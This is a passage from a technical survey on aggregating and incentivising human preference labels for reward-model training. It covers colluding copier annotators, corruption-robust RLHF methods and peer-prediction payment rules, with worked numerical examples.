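|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 2 | ½(0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) = 0.2056 | 41.1% |
| 3 to 1 | 8 | ½(0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.2³ × 0.8) = 0.0544 | 43.5% |
| 2 to 2 | 6 | 0.8² × 0.2² = 0.0256 | 15.4% |

The average logarithm of these probabilities is about −2.48, which brings the total to −4.56. The false explanation therefore has the higher likelihood, even though the honest annotators outnumber the copiers. Over 100 pairs, it makes the labels about 10⁴⁷ times more probable than the true explanation does, and more pairs widen the gap.

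EM quickly converges to the false explanation. The copied list wins a majority whenever at least one honest annotator agrees with it, so at the start the copiers agree with the majority on 79% of pairs and each honest annotator does so on 71%. After one round, the estimated accuracies are 0.90 for the copiers and 0.58 for the honest annotators, and after two they are nearly 1 and 0.5. The final answers are right on half of the pairs, while a plain majority vote would have been right on 70%.

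This happens because the model assumes that annotators make errors independently. Three people who make independent mistakes will almost never agree on 100 pairs in a row unless all three are close to perfect. A common source would explain the agreement much better, but the model has no parameter for one.

The list still wins with two copiers instead of three against the same four annotators, with a log-likelihood of −3.47 compared with −3.87 for the truth. In a large crowd with an accuracy of 0.8, each copier shifts the log-likelihood difference by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per pair toward the list, while each honest annotator shifts it by only about 0.19 toward the truth. A list can therefore win once about 22% of the annotators copy it.

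Copiers can distort the labels without intending any harm. If the three copiers all pick the longer response, and the longer response is better 60% of the time, EM estimates the copiers' accuracy as 1 and the honest annotators' as 0.56. A reward model trained on the resulting labels would learn to reward length.

### Allowing for correlated errors

One remedy is to give the model the missing parameter. In Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, the starting point is how often two annotators j and k agree:

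P(j and k agree) = 1 − ε_j − ε_k + 2ε_j ε_k + 2c_jk.

Here ε_j is annotator j's overall error rate, and the covariance c_jk measures whether j and k tend to be wrong on the same tasks. The one-coin model sets every c_jk to zero. In the example, two copiers agree on every pair, which fits error rates of 0.5 and a covariance of 0.25. Two honest annotators agree on 68% of pairs, which fits error rates of 0.2 and a covariance of zero.

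The same agreement rates fit the false explanation, in which the copiers make no errors and the honest annotators have error rates of 0.5 and covariances of 0.09 with one another. To rule out such explanations, Kleindessner and Awasthi assume that at least n/2 + 2 of the n annotators follow the one-coin model and have error rates below one half, but they don't need to know which ones. The others can be wrong on any tasks and can copy one another perfectly, but their labels can depend only on the task, not on the honest annotators' labels.

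Under this assumption, at most one set of error rates and covariances fits the true agreement rates. In the example, four annotators are free of covariance in the correct explanation and only three in the false one, so choosing the explanation with more such annotators gives the right answer. But the guarantee requires at least seven honest annotators when there are three copiers. Kleindessner and Awasthi construct a case with exactly half of the annotators honest in which either half could be the honest one.

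The method also needs a lot of data. If every measured agreement rate is within a small β of its true value, the estimated error rates are within C β^(1/4) of their true values, where C is a constant. Since β is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks that two annotators share, halving this bound takes 256 times as many shared tasks. Once the error rates are known, a weighted vote can leave out the annotators who seem correlated, or give each annotator the weight 1 − 2ε, where ε is the annotator's error rate. This weight is zero for the copiers.

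Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, instead use the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement. When errors are independent, this difference equals (1 − 2ε_j)(1 − 2ε_k), a product of one number per annotator. In the example, it is 0.36 for two honest annotators and 0 for an honest annotator and a copier. The formula also gives 0 for two copiers, but their actual difference is 1 because they always agree. Their algorithm fits the products while filtering out extreme values and can handle a minority of annotators who deviate arbitrarily.

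The one-half limit also appears in work on Bradley-Terry comparisons. In *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar and Rajkumar, 2022), the adversaries know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm, and can collude. Even a small constant fraction of them makes Rank Centrality, a standard ranking method, unreliable, but the paper's replacement gives a reliable ranking as long as most voters are honest. The method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* can in principle work with only K² honest annotators, where K is the number of possible labels, so four would be enough with two labels. However, its adversaries cannot see the honest labels, and the number of adversaries it can actually tolerate depends on what other information is available.

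### Reputation from disagreements

*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) allows for stronger adversaries, who collude, see every honest label and have unlimited computing power. Its method penalizes disagreement by giving one penalty point to each side of every contested task. The soft version divides the point equally among the annotators on that side, so an annotator alone on a side receives the whole point.

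In the copied-list example, the soft version penalises honest annotators more than copiers. The copiers always give the same label as each other, so they average 0.19 points per pair, while honest annotators are sometimes alone in their label and average 0.25. Removing the annotators with the most points would therefore remove honest ones first. Jagabathula and colleagues also show that sophisticated adversaries can defeat this version.

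The hard version gives each side's whole point to one representative, choosing representatives to spread the points as evenly as possible. It then accepts the answer whose representative has fewer points. With only seven annotators, this method cannot separate the copiers from the rest, because it can spread the points equally over everyone.

It works better in a large project. Suppose 100 honest annotators, who are always right, split 1,000 tasks evenly, with three of them labeling each task. Five adversaries who label every task wrong would outvote the honest annotators on each one, and both majority voting and EM would get all 1,000 wrong. Under the hard version, the five adversaries have to share 1,000 points, or 200 each, while each honest annotator needs to carry only 10, so the honest answers win. More generally, k adversaries can affect at most as many tasks as the 2k most heavily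 loaded honest annotators carry. Here, the five adversaries can affect at most 100 tasks, and some strategy lets them affect at least 20.

The guarantee requires at least one correct honest label on every task, and the bound grows if some honest annotators make mistakes. Some damage is unavoidable, since Jagabathula and colleagues prove that k adversaries can make themselves indistinguishable from k honest annotators when the method has no outside information about the annotators. On five real datasets, removing up to ten annotators their methods flagged raised the accuracy of six aggregation methods by an average of 9.8%.

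For subjective questions, Jagabathula and colleagues define the true label as the population's majority opinion. An honest annotator with unusual tastes therefore receives penalties in the same way as an adversarial one.

### How trusted ratings lift the one-half limit

If dishonest annotators are in the majority, they can imitate an honest crowd with different opinions, and it is impossible to tell from the labels alone which group is honest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) resolves this ambiguity by having a manager personally rate a few items. The method needs only a fraction α of the raters to be reliable, and α can be well below one half. It works even if the other raters collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave.

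The goal is to find the best fraction β of the items, such as the best tenth of a set of responses. Each rater scores a random selection. Two raters may have no items in common, so the algorithm fills in the missing ratings by fitting a simple overall pattern (a low-rank matrix) in which many raters have the same favourites. The reliable raters, a fraction α of the total, should form one large group with similar favourites. At most 1/α separate groups can be that large, so if a fifth of the raters are reliable, there are at most five candidates. The manager then rates some randomly chosen items, and the algorithm uses the raters whose favourites score best in the manager's ratings. The manager rates last, so the adversaries cannot adapt to those ratings.

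With 99% probability, the average quality of the selected items is at most ε below that of the best ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the manager needs to rate 1/(βε²) items and each rater needs to rate 1/(βα³ε⁴). To find the best tenth (β = 0.1) to within ε = 0.1, the manager rates about 1,000 items, however large the dataset, and each rater rates 800,000 if half of the raters are reliable (α = 0.5). No annotator could rate that many. Steinhardt and colleagues say the requirement for raters is probably not optimal, whereas the manager's is close to the minimum possible.

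The guarantee also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and broadly rank items as the manager does, so the standard of truth is the manager's view rather than the majority's. Reliable raters who all copied a chatbot would violate the independence assumption, even if the chatbot usually agreed with the manager.

Trusted labels can be more useful for choosing between explanations than as extra data for the model. Suppose a manager correctly labels 10 of the 100 pairs in the copied-list example, and a developer adds these labels to the Dawid-Skene model. The list is wrong on about five of them, but the model can fit these errors by lowering the copiers' estimated accuracy from 1 to 0.95. The false explanation still has the higher log-likelihood, by about 50. Ten labels are enough if the manager instead labels pairs where the list and the honest vote disagree, and uses the results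 to choose between the two explanations. The manager would agree with the honest vote on about nine of the ten.

### Learning from corrupted preferences

Most of these methods need several labels per item and a record of who gave them, which preference datasets often lack. Other researchers therefore assume a limit on the number of corrupted labels and don't try to identify the annotators. A small share of corrupted labels can shift a reward model if an adversary chooses them, though random errors do less damage. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers for one reward model, and swapping 33% did so for a larger one. As more labels were swapped, the scores also became more closely correlated with response length.

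*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides existing defences into those that assume a particular kind of noise and those that prepare for the worst case among many similar datasets. A simple example of the first kind, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, assumes that each label flips at random with a known probability ε. It replaces the usual loss L by

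((1 − ε) L(winner, loser) − ε L(loser, winner)) / (1 − 2ε).

If ten annotators split 7 to 3 and ε is 0.1, the corrected share for the winner is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75, and the score gap rises from 0.85 to ln 3 ≈ 1.10. At ε = 1/2 the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero. The correction works for random flips, but an adversary's flips are not random.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can inspect the data and change any fraction ε of the comparisons, including the features of the responses. The method estimates the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which fits it to whichever fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons it can explain best. Searching every subset would take too long, so the algorithm alternates between fitting the reward and keeping the comparisons that are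 most probable under it. The method then chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward consistent with the data.

The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the possible responses. When the data vary enough in every direction that matters to the reward, the loss in performance is roughly proportional to ε. Under weaker conditions, it grows like √ε or ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.01, these three rates are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by factors that grow with the number of features and the length of the task. The theory assumes that rewards are linear in known features. Collecting more data does not remove the loss if the corrupted share stays the same.

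*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong et al., 2024) keeps every label but gives each one its own correction δ_i. Its method, R³M, models the probability of label i as σ(r_winner − r_loser + δ_i) and adds a penalty λ|δ_i| to the loss. This limits the magnitude of each label's gradient with respect to the score difference to at most λ. With λ = 0.5, a label that contradicts the current scores by 3 points has a gradient magnitude of 0.5 instead of 0.95.

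Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the rewards is at most proportional to (4s + C₀M)/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels, M the number of prompt-response combinations, n the number of labels and C₀ a constant. This bound goes to zero only if s grows more slowly than n, so it stays above zero if dishonest annotators always supply 5% of the labels.

The theorem also shows no advantage for R³M over ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting. At the penalty weight it uses, any nonzero δ increases the penalty by more than it improves the likelihood, so every δ is zero and the two methods are the same. The evidence for R³M is therefore experimental. Bukharin and colleagues tested it with Llama-2 7B on dialogue and summarisation, using Claude 3 as the judge. Adding R³M to DPO gave better results than DPO alone, including when they flipped some labels at random.

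Trimming and R³M both treat improbable labels as suspect, which can exaggerate an honest majority's view. Suppose all ten annotators in the 7 to 3 split are honest. Trimming a tenth of the labels removes one of the three dissenting labels and raises the gap from 0.85 to ln(7/2) ≈ 1.25, while R³M with λ = 0.5 raises it to 1.30.

A defence that ignores which response won avoids this bias. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study DPO for a simple class of models when an attacker flips at most K of N labels. In these models, the effect of a flip on the training gradient depends only on how much the two responses differ, so a developer can calculate it in advance. The Trim-K defence removes the K pairs whose flips would have the largest effect, whatever their labels. Soft-Trim-K gives such pairs less weight instead.

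Yang and colleagues bound how far training with Trim-K can be from training on clean data by adding the effect of the remaining flips to the distortion from removing pairs. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and at most 50 flips, and a flip has an effect of 2 on the 50 highest-impact pairs and at most 1 on the others. Without any defence, the flips can shift the average gradient by at most 50 × 2/1,000 = 0.10. If Trim-K removes the top 50 pairs, the remaining flips can shift it by at most 50/950 ≈ 0.053, but the removal itself can add as much as 0.15, for a total of about 0.20. The worst-case guarantee is then weaker than with no defence, unless the removed pairs resemble the rest. In their experiments, Trim-K helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-impact pairs.

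Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a system that receives one comparison per round while it learns, with at most C flipped labels in total. The system gives less weight to comparisons where its reward estimate is uncertain. When the goal is ordinary average performance, its total loss over T rounds, compared with the best policy, grows like √T + C, apart from shared factors. Over 10,000 rounds, about 100 flipped labels would add roughly as much loss as the learning itself. If a constant share of labels were flipped, the loss from them would eventually dominate, because C would grow as fast as T.

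These guarantees all limit the damage from wrong labels, regardless of why annotators submit them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) separates this work from the study of strategic annotators, who misreport because they expect to gain from the result. Limiting the damage does not by itself give those annotators a reason to be honest.

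## Paying annotators for agreement with their peers

Payment can give annotators a reason to be honest, at least if they care more about money than about the model. A flat fee per label doesn't, because annotators earn as much for clicking at random as for judging carefully. Paying for correct labels would, but nobody knows the correct label for most comparisons. Peer prediction instead pays annotators according to how their reports relate to those of other annotators. It aims for a truthful equilibrium, in which each annotator earns the most by reporting honestly as long as the others do. The theory normally assumes that annotators want only to maximise their average pay. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* that this leaves out, for example, a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers.

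### Guessing the common answer

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays an annotator 1 for giving the same label as a randomly chosen peer and 0 otherwise. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) shows that this rule can pay more for a false report than for an honest one. In its example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85% of its buyers and a bad one 45%, so 65% of buyers are satisfied. A dissatisfied buyer concludes that the product is probably bad, but still expects the next buyer to be satisfied with probability 0.54. Under output agreement, that buyer earns 0.46 on average by reporting the truth and 0.54 by claiming to be satisfied.

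Output agreement is truthful only if all annotators believe their own answer is also their peer's most likely answer, as Frongillo and Witkowski note in *A Geometric Method to Construct Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms*. This condition often fails when one answer is much more common than the other. For example, annotators who find a rare safety problem in a response will usually expect their peers to have missed it.

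### Scoring the forecast behind a report

Miller and colleagues still compare each annotator with a peer, but the collector first turns the annotator's report into a forecast of the peer's report. In the example, "satisfied" becomes a forecast that the peer will be satisfied with probability 0.71, and "dissatisfied" becomes a forecast of 0.54. The collector then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best average score when they state what they believe. The logarithmic rule, for instance, pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the peer's actual report.

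For the dissatisfied buyer, the two options are now worth

honest: 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69,

lying: 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75.

Honest reporting pays best because an annotator who reports "dissatisfied" is now betting that the peer is less likely than usual to be satisfied, rather than that the peer will be dissatisfied too. The scores are negative, but the collector can add a constant to every payment without changing anyone's incentives.

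With two possible reports, every rule that bases payment on a person's own report and a peer's has a break-even forecast of the peer's report, at which either report has the same expected payment. Under output agreement it is 50%, so anyone who thinks the peer is more likely than not to be satisfied will report "satisfied". Under the logarithmic rule in this example it is about 63%. The dissatisfied buyer's forecast is 54%, so output agreement makes that buyer lie and the logarithmic rule doesn't. Frongillo and Witkowski prove a geometric version of this for any number of labels. They also note that every such rule works only for some beliefs, since the same forecast can follow from different judgments.

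The collector therefore has to know what annotators believe, which Frongillo and Witkowski consider the main practical weakness of the method. Suppose a buyer has reason to think that this seller's products are good 80% of the time, while the collector still assumes 50%. Even after a bad experience, the buyer sees a 66% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied. This is above the break-even point of 63%, so the buyer again expects to earn more by lying. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past ratings, or letting raters report their prior beliefs before they see the product. With Bayesian truth serum, the subject of the next section, the collector asks annotators for forecasts directly.

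Motivating effort can also require large stakes. Suppose a buyer values the effort of examining the product at 10 cents. A buyer who skips the examination does best by always reporting "satisfied", and loses only about 0.024 points on average. To make the effort worthwhile, the collector has to pay about $4.15 per point, so the payment for a single report varies by about $3.70 between the best and worst outcomes.

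### Subtracting agreement on different tasks

If annotators label several tasks, their reports can take the place of the collector's prior knowledge. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, reward agreement on the same task but subtract the agreement that would occur anyway. In a simple form of their rule, Ana's pay for task 1 is

(1 if Ana's label on task 1 matches Ben's label on task 1) − (1 if it matches Ben's label on task 2).

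An annotator who always gives the same answer earns nothing on average. If Ana always reports "satisfied" and Ben is honest, her label matches his 65% of the time on either task, and the two terms cancel. If both always report "satisfied", she gets 1 − 1 = 0. A dissatisfied Ana expects 0.46 − 0.35 = 0.11 if she reports honestly and 0.54 − 0.65 = −0.11 if she lies. The break-even forecast is now 65%, the overall rate at which Ben reports "satisfied". The collector does not need to know this rate in advance, because Ben's reports supply it through the second term.

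Dasgupta and Ghosh also model effort. An annotator who makes no effort is right half the time, and one who makes an effort is right with a higher probability p. If a share π of the tasks have the answer "good", Ana's average pay for honest reporting works out to

2 (2p_Ana − 1)(2p_Ben − 1) π(1 − π).

With two annotators who are each right 80% of the time and two equally common answers, the expected payment is 0.18. It falls to zero if either annotator guesses, so effort pays only when the peer also makes an effort. It falls to 0.065 if 90% of tasks have the same answer, so the incentive is weakest when annotators are looking for something rare.

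Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. This holds even if annotators differ in ability and use different strategies on different tasks. The proof assumes that each task has only two possible answers, one of them correct, and that all tasks look alike before anyone works on them.

### More than two labels

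Exact matching works less well when some labels are close in meaning. Suppose annotators say whether response a is much better than b, slightly better, or worse, and use these labels 25%, 35% and 40% of the time. Ana and Ben both say "much better" on 10% of pairs. If their labels were unrelated, this would happen on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of pairs, so the excess is 3.75 percentage points. The table gives the excess for every combination of labels in one such population.

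| Ana's judgment | Ben: much better | Ben: slightly better | Ben: worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | +3.75 | +3.25 | −7 |
| Slightly better | +3.25 | +0.75 | −4 |
| Worse | −7 | −4 | +11 |

Shnayder and colleagues call this table the Delta matrix. Their correlated agreement mechanism counts two labels as agreeing if the pair's entry is positive, even if the labels differ. As before, Ana earns 1 for agreement on the same task and loses 1 for agreement on different tasks. On average, honest annotators earn the sum of the positive entries, which is 0.22 here.

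With exact matching they would earn only the sum of the diagonal, 0.155. They could raise this to 0.22 by both reporting "slightly better" whenever they judge a to be much better, which throws away information. Correlated agreement removes that advantage, because honest reporting also pays 0.22. But it doesn't penalize combining the two reports in this way, since the first two rows of the table have the same signs. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), correlated agreement makes honesty strictly better than any deviation if no two rows and no two columns have the same pattern of signs.

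Shnayder and colleagues therefore prove a slightly weaker property, informed truthfulness, which means that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty and that strategies that ignore the annotator's own judgment pay strictly less. The collector needs to know only the signs in the table, and can estimate them from the reports when there are many tasks. The problem of neighbouring labels does occur in practice. Shnayder and colleagues found that peer grades from a large online course platform did not meet the condition under which exact matching is safe.

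### Why garbling a judgment cannot help

The sum of the positive entries is half the sum of all the entries' absolute values. This sum is zero when Ana's and Ben's labels are independent and grows as either label becomes more informative about the other, so it is a measure of mutual information, though not the usual logarithmic one. In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) generalize this by proposing to pay each annotator the mutual information between their reports and a peer's. Their approach works with any measure of mutual information that cannot increase when someone processes the data, and they show that it covers the scoring-rule method, Bayesian truth serum and Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

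A dishonest strategy is a form of data processing, as *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) also observes. Ana starts with her judgment and turns it into a report, perhaps with some randomness. For the measure above, a short calculation shows why this cannot raise her score. Write D(i, j) for the excess when Ana judges i and Ben reports j, and F(i, r) for the probability that Ana reports r after judging i. The excess for her report r is then

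D′(r, j) = sum over i of F(i, r) D(i, j).

The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values, and the probabilities F(i, r) add up to 1 over all reports r. The total of the absolute values therefore stays the same or falls. In the product example, honest reporting under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule earns 0.08 on average. If Ana randomly reverses one report in ten, the average payment falls to 0.064.

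Reversing every report loses no information, so if all annotators do it, they earn as much as if they were honest. The reliability models had the same sign ambiguity, and resolving it takes some outside knowledge in both cases. The argument also covers only reports derived from an annotator's own judgment of the responses. If several annotators instead report which response is longer, without judging either, the mutual information between their reports can be higher than between honest ones.

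### Comparisons are not identical tasks

Subtracting agreement on different tasks makes sense if the answer to the second task gives no information about the answer to the first. Comparisons that share responses violate this condition, because if a beats a′ and a′ beats a″, then a probably beats a″.

Suppose three responses are in random order of quality and annotators judge each pair correctly with probability 0.8. Two annotators who both compare a with a′ agree 68% of the time. If one compares a with a′ and the other compares a with a″, they agree on whether a wins 56% of the time, because a good response tends to win both comparisons. Using the comparison of a with a″ as the "different task" in Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would cut honest pay from 0.18 to 0.12, and the rule's proof would no longer apply.

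A collector can avoid this by taking the second task from an unrelated prompt. But the first term still requires two annotators to label the same pair, which most collectors of preference data don't pay for.

### The bonus-penalty payment

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, make use of the links between comparisons instead of avoiding them. Three annotators each judge a different pair:

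- Ana compares a with a′.
- Ben compares a″ with a′.
- Cleo compares a″ with a.

Each reports s = 1 if the first-named response is better and s = −1 if the second is. Ana's pay is

s_Ana s_Ben − s_Ana s_Cleo,

which rewards her for agreeing with Ben and penalises her for agreeing with Cleo. If Ana finds a better than a′, she has learned something good about a and something bad about a′. She should then expect a″ to have a better chance against a′ than against a, so Ben is more likely than Cleo to report 1. If she finds a′ better, Ben is more likely than Cleo to report −1. Chen, Feng and Yu call this uniform dominance: whatever Ana's judgment is, Ben's is more likely to match it than Cleo's.

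In the example with an accuracy of 0.8, any two annotators are both right or both wrong with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Response a′ is the best or worst of the three in four of the six possible orders. In those orders a and a″ both beat it or both lose to it, so the correct answers for Ana and Ben are the same two-thirds of the time. They therefore agree with probability (2/3) × 0.68 + (1/3) × 0.32 = 0.56. The correct answers for Ana and Cleo are the same only one-third of the time, so they agree with probability 0.44. Each product is 1 when the two annotators agree and −1 when they disagree, so honest pay averages 2 × (0.56 − 0.44) = 0.24.

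The payment can also be read as a test of transitivity. When Ben's and Cleo's reports together imply an answer to Ana's question, she earns 2 for giving that answer and loses 2 for contradicting it. The table lists the cases where Ana judges a to be better.

| Ben reports | Cleo reports | Implied answer | Probability | Pay if Ana reports a | Pay if Ana reports a′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a″ beats a′ | a beats a″ | a beats a′ | 28% | 2 | −2 |
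| a′ beats a″ | a″ beats a | a′ beats a | 16% | −2 | 2 |
| a″ beats a′ | a″ beats a | None | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| a′ beats a″ | a beats a″ | None | 28% | 0 | 0 |

An honest annotator earns 2 × 0.28 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.24 on average, and one who lies earns −0.24. Always choosing the first-named response earns 0 on average, whether the other two are honest or do the same. Honest annotators still lose 2 on 16% of their comparisons, so individual payments are noisy, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, more than five times the average. Over 100 independent comparisons, an honest annotator would have about a 3% chance of a negative total. Chen, Feng and Yu suggest reducing the noise by averaging over several choices of annotators for the roles of Ben and Cleo.

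An annotator's incentive to read the responses is the 0.24 points that honest work earns over a random click. If the annotator values the effort of a careful comparison at 10 cents, the collector has to pay at least 42 cents per point. Adding 2 points to every payment would keep anyone from owing money without changing the incentives.

### What the theorem guarantees

Chen, Feng and Yu prove uniform dominance for models with strong stochastic transitivity. In such models, if a usually beats a′ and a′ usually beats a″, then a beats a″ more often than a beats a′ or a′ beats a″. The Bradley-Terry model has this property because the score gap between a and a″ is the sum of the other two gaps. The example with a constant accuracy of 0.8 does not quite meet this definition, but the proof needs only uniform dominance, which Chen, Feng and Yu verify for the example by direct calculation.

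They also assume that annotators have no reason to favour any response before looking, and that annotators are interchangeable. Under these assumptions, honest reporting is a strict equilibrium, so each annotator loses by deviating alone. No equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more, and the only other one that pays as much is the one in which everyone reverses their reports. The theorem does not cover equilibria in which annotators use different strategies. Some of these may pay more, but Chen, Feng and Yu consider them unlikely because they would require complex coordination.

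Weaker forms of transitivity are not enough to make honesty the most profitable strategy. In one counterexample, the better of two neighbouring items wins 90% of the time, but the best item beats the worst only 60% of the time. Honest annotators then earn about −0.21 per comparison and would earn more by lying. Something like this could happen if people find it easy to compare two similar responses but hard to compare a careful refusal with a helpful but risky answer.

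The rule suits preference data in that no two annotators need to judge the same pair in the same order. However, other annotators must have compared both responses in each pair with the same third response. With three responses to a prompt, this requires comparing each of the three pairs in both orders, for six comparisons in total. A collector can make any set of comparisons suitable by adding others, which increases the total at most sixfold.

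Assuming that annotators are interchangeable is a strong assumption when their tastes differ. If Ana's preferences are the exact opposite of Ben's and Cleo's, she earns −0.24 by being honest and 0.24 by lying. Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge this problem for polarised questions, such as political ones, but consider the assumption more reasonable for judging the quality of a language model's answers. They also leave out annotators' effort and any motive other than pay.

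*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan), presented at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, models annotators who choose both how hard to work and whether to report honestly. It proposes a mechanism called Acyclic Peer Agreement and defines three properties the mechanism should have: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility and Effort Competitiveness. The paper proves none of the three, and its abstract states only that the researchers "hope to prove" that the mechanism can satisfy them.

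### Sushi and Lady Gaga

To test whether real preferences are similar enough for the rule to work, Chen, Feng and Yu used a dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They started with 249 women aged 30 to 49 from one part of Japan who had each spent more than five minutes on the ranking. For each person, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other people at random, calculated the payment from the rankings, and averaged it over 100 such draws.

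Of the 249 women, 76.3% received a positive average payment, compared with about half when Chen, Feng and Yu replaced everyone's answers with random ones. Their mean payment was 0.137. Selecting similar people made little difference, as the mean among all 5,000 people was 0.138 and 78.5% had a positive average payment. In the smallest group, 69.6% of the 23 women from the Hokuriku region did. Strong transitivity held for only 69% of the triples of sushi in the main group, so the payment rule seems to tolerate some violations of its assumptions.

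Annotators in the three-response example would earn a mean of 0.138 if their accuracy were 73%. Chance explains part of why 21.5% of people had no positive payment, since with only 100 draws each, roughly one in six people with average tastes would fall in that group. The rest probably have preferences that differ from most others', and the rule pays such people less for being honest.

A second test used data from the music site Last.fm, with 1,892 users and 12,704 friendships. The question was whether a user listens to a given artist, and the payment rewarded agreement with a friend and penalised agreement with a non-friend. For Lady Gaga, whom 32% of the users listened to, the average payment was 0.37 and 76% of users received a positive one. Random answers earned close to zero. For the Beatles, the average was 0.137, with 68.5% positive. The bonus-penalty rule therefore also works without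 comparisons, as long as one peer is more likely than another to agree with the annotator, and it works better the larger that difference is.

Neither test paid anyone. Instead, Chen, Feng and Yu calculated what people would have earned from answers they had already given for other reasons. The results show that honest answers would have earned more than random ones, but they don't show whether people would understand the payment rule or take more care because of it.

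### When pay is not proportional to the score

All the guarantees so far concern average scores, so they may fail if the collector pays a bonus only for scores above a threshold, or rehires only the annotators with the highest scores. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem using peer truth serum, a rule that pays more for agreement on rare answers. If a share R of people give an answer, matching a peer on it earns 1/R.

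In the product example, a match on "satisfied" scores 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54 and a match on "dissatisfied" scores 1/0.35 ≈ 2.86. Honest buyers average 1.18 per report, compared with 1.00 for buyers who always report "dissatisfied". But honest buyers score 2.86 only 16% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. If only scores above 2 earn a bonus, always reporting "dissatisfied" is the better strategy.

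Zhang and colleagues therefore look for rules with stochastically dominant truthfulness. Under such a rule, when peers are honest, honesty gives an annotator at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as lying does. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score, whatever the bonus scheme and however much they dislike risk. The bonus-penalty payment has this property for a single comparison, because honesty makes a score of 2 more likely than −2, and lying only swaps those two probabilities. Zhang and colleagues find that the other common rules have this property only if the annotators' judgments meet strong conditions.

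A lottery can give any truthful rule with bounded scores the property, if the score sets the annotator's chance of winning a fixed prize. Miller and colleagues had already proposed this for raters who dislike risk. But a lottery makes pay reflect the quality of someone's work much less reliably. Over 100 independent comparisons with scores like those in the 0.24 example, the average scores of an honest and a random annotator differ by about 1.8 standard deviations. If a single lottery based on the average score determines pay, the difference in pay is only 0.12 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues recover part of the loss by splitting the tasks into groups and holding a lottery for each. With 100 separate lotteries, the difference is about 1.2 standard deviations.

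For questions with two answers, Zhang and colleagues propose another rule, enforced agreement. The collector sets in advance how often each answer should occur, then changes randomly chosen surplus answers before counting an annotator's matches with a peer. If the target is 50 of each and an annotator picks the first response on 70 of 100 pairs, the collector switches 20 of those picks. Annotators therefore gain nothing by overreporting a common answer. When two annotators' signals are positively correlated, the rule is stochastically dominant truthful, and in most of the simulations it distinguished effort better than other rules with that property. The rule suits preference labels well, because a collector who randomises the order of the responses already expects each position to win about half the time.

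### Plain agreement on rankings

Randomising the order also removes much of the original objection to output agreement, which was that satisfied buyers outnumbered dissatisfied ones, so a dissatisfied buyer could expect most peers to disagree. When two responses appear in random order, neither position is more likely to be chosen in advance. The overall rate then equals output agreement's break-even forecast of 50%, and an annotator who prefers one response has reason to expect that a peer will too.

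*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with a rule for annotators who rank several items. The rule pays an annotator 1 for each pair that they and a peer put in the same order and −1 for each pair they order differently, the same count used in Kendall's tau. The main assumption is that, for any two items, an annotator's judgment is more likely to follow the true order than to reverse it, whatever the annotator thinks of the other items. This allows some annotators to be noisier than others. Under this assumption the rule is stochastically dominant truthful, so the guarantee also holds for threshold bonuses.

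Annotators could all submit the same fixed ranking and earn the maximum. To prevent this, one can shuffle the items separately for each annotator and, if they are language-model responses, also rephrase them. If everyone then ranks the items in the order shown, any two annotators agree on half of the pairs on average, and their average payment is zero. Honest annotators who judge pairs correctly 80% of the time would earn an average of 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 per pair, which is their rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that honesty pays at least as much as any strategy that doesn't depend on how the items are labeled, and that only a complete reversal by everyone ties with it.

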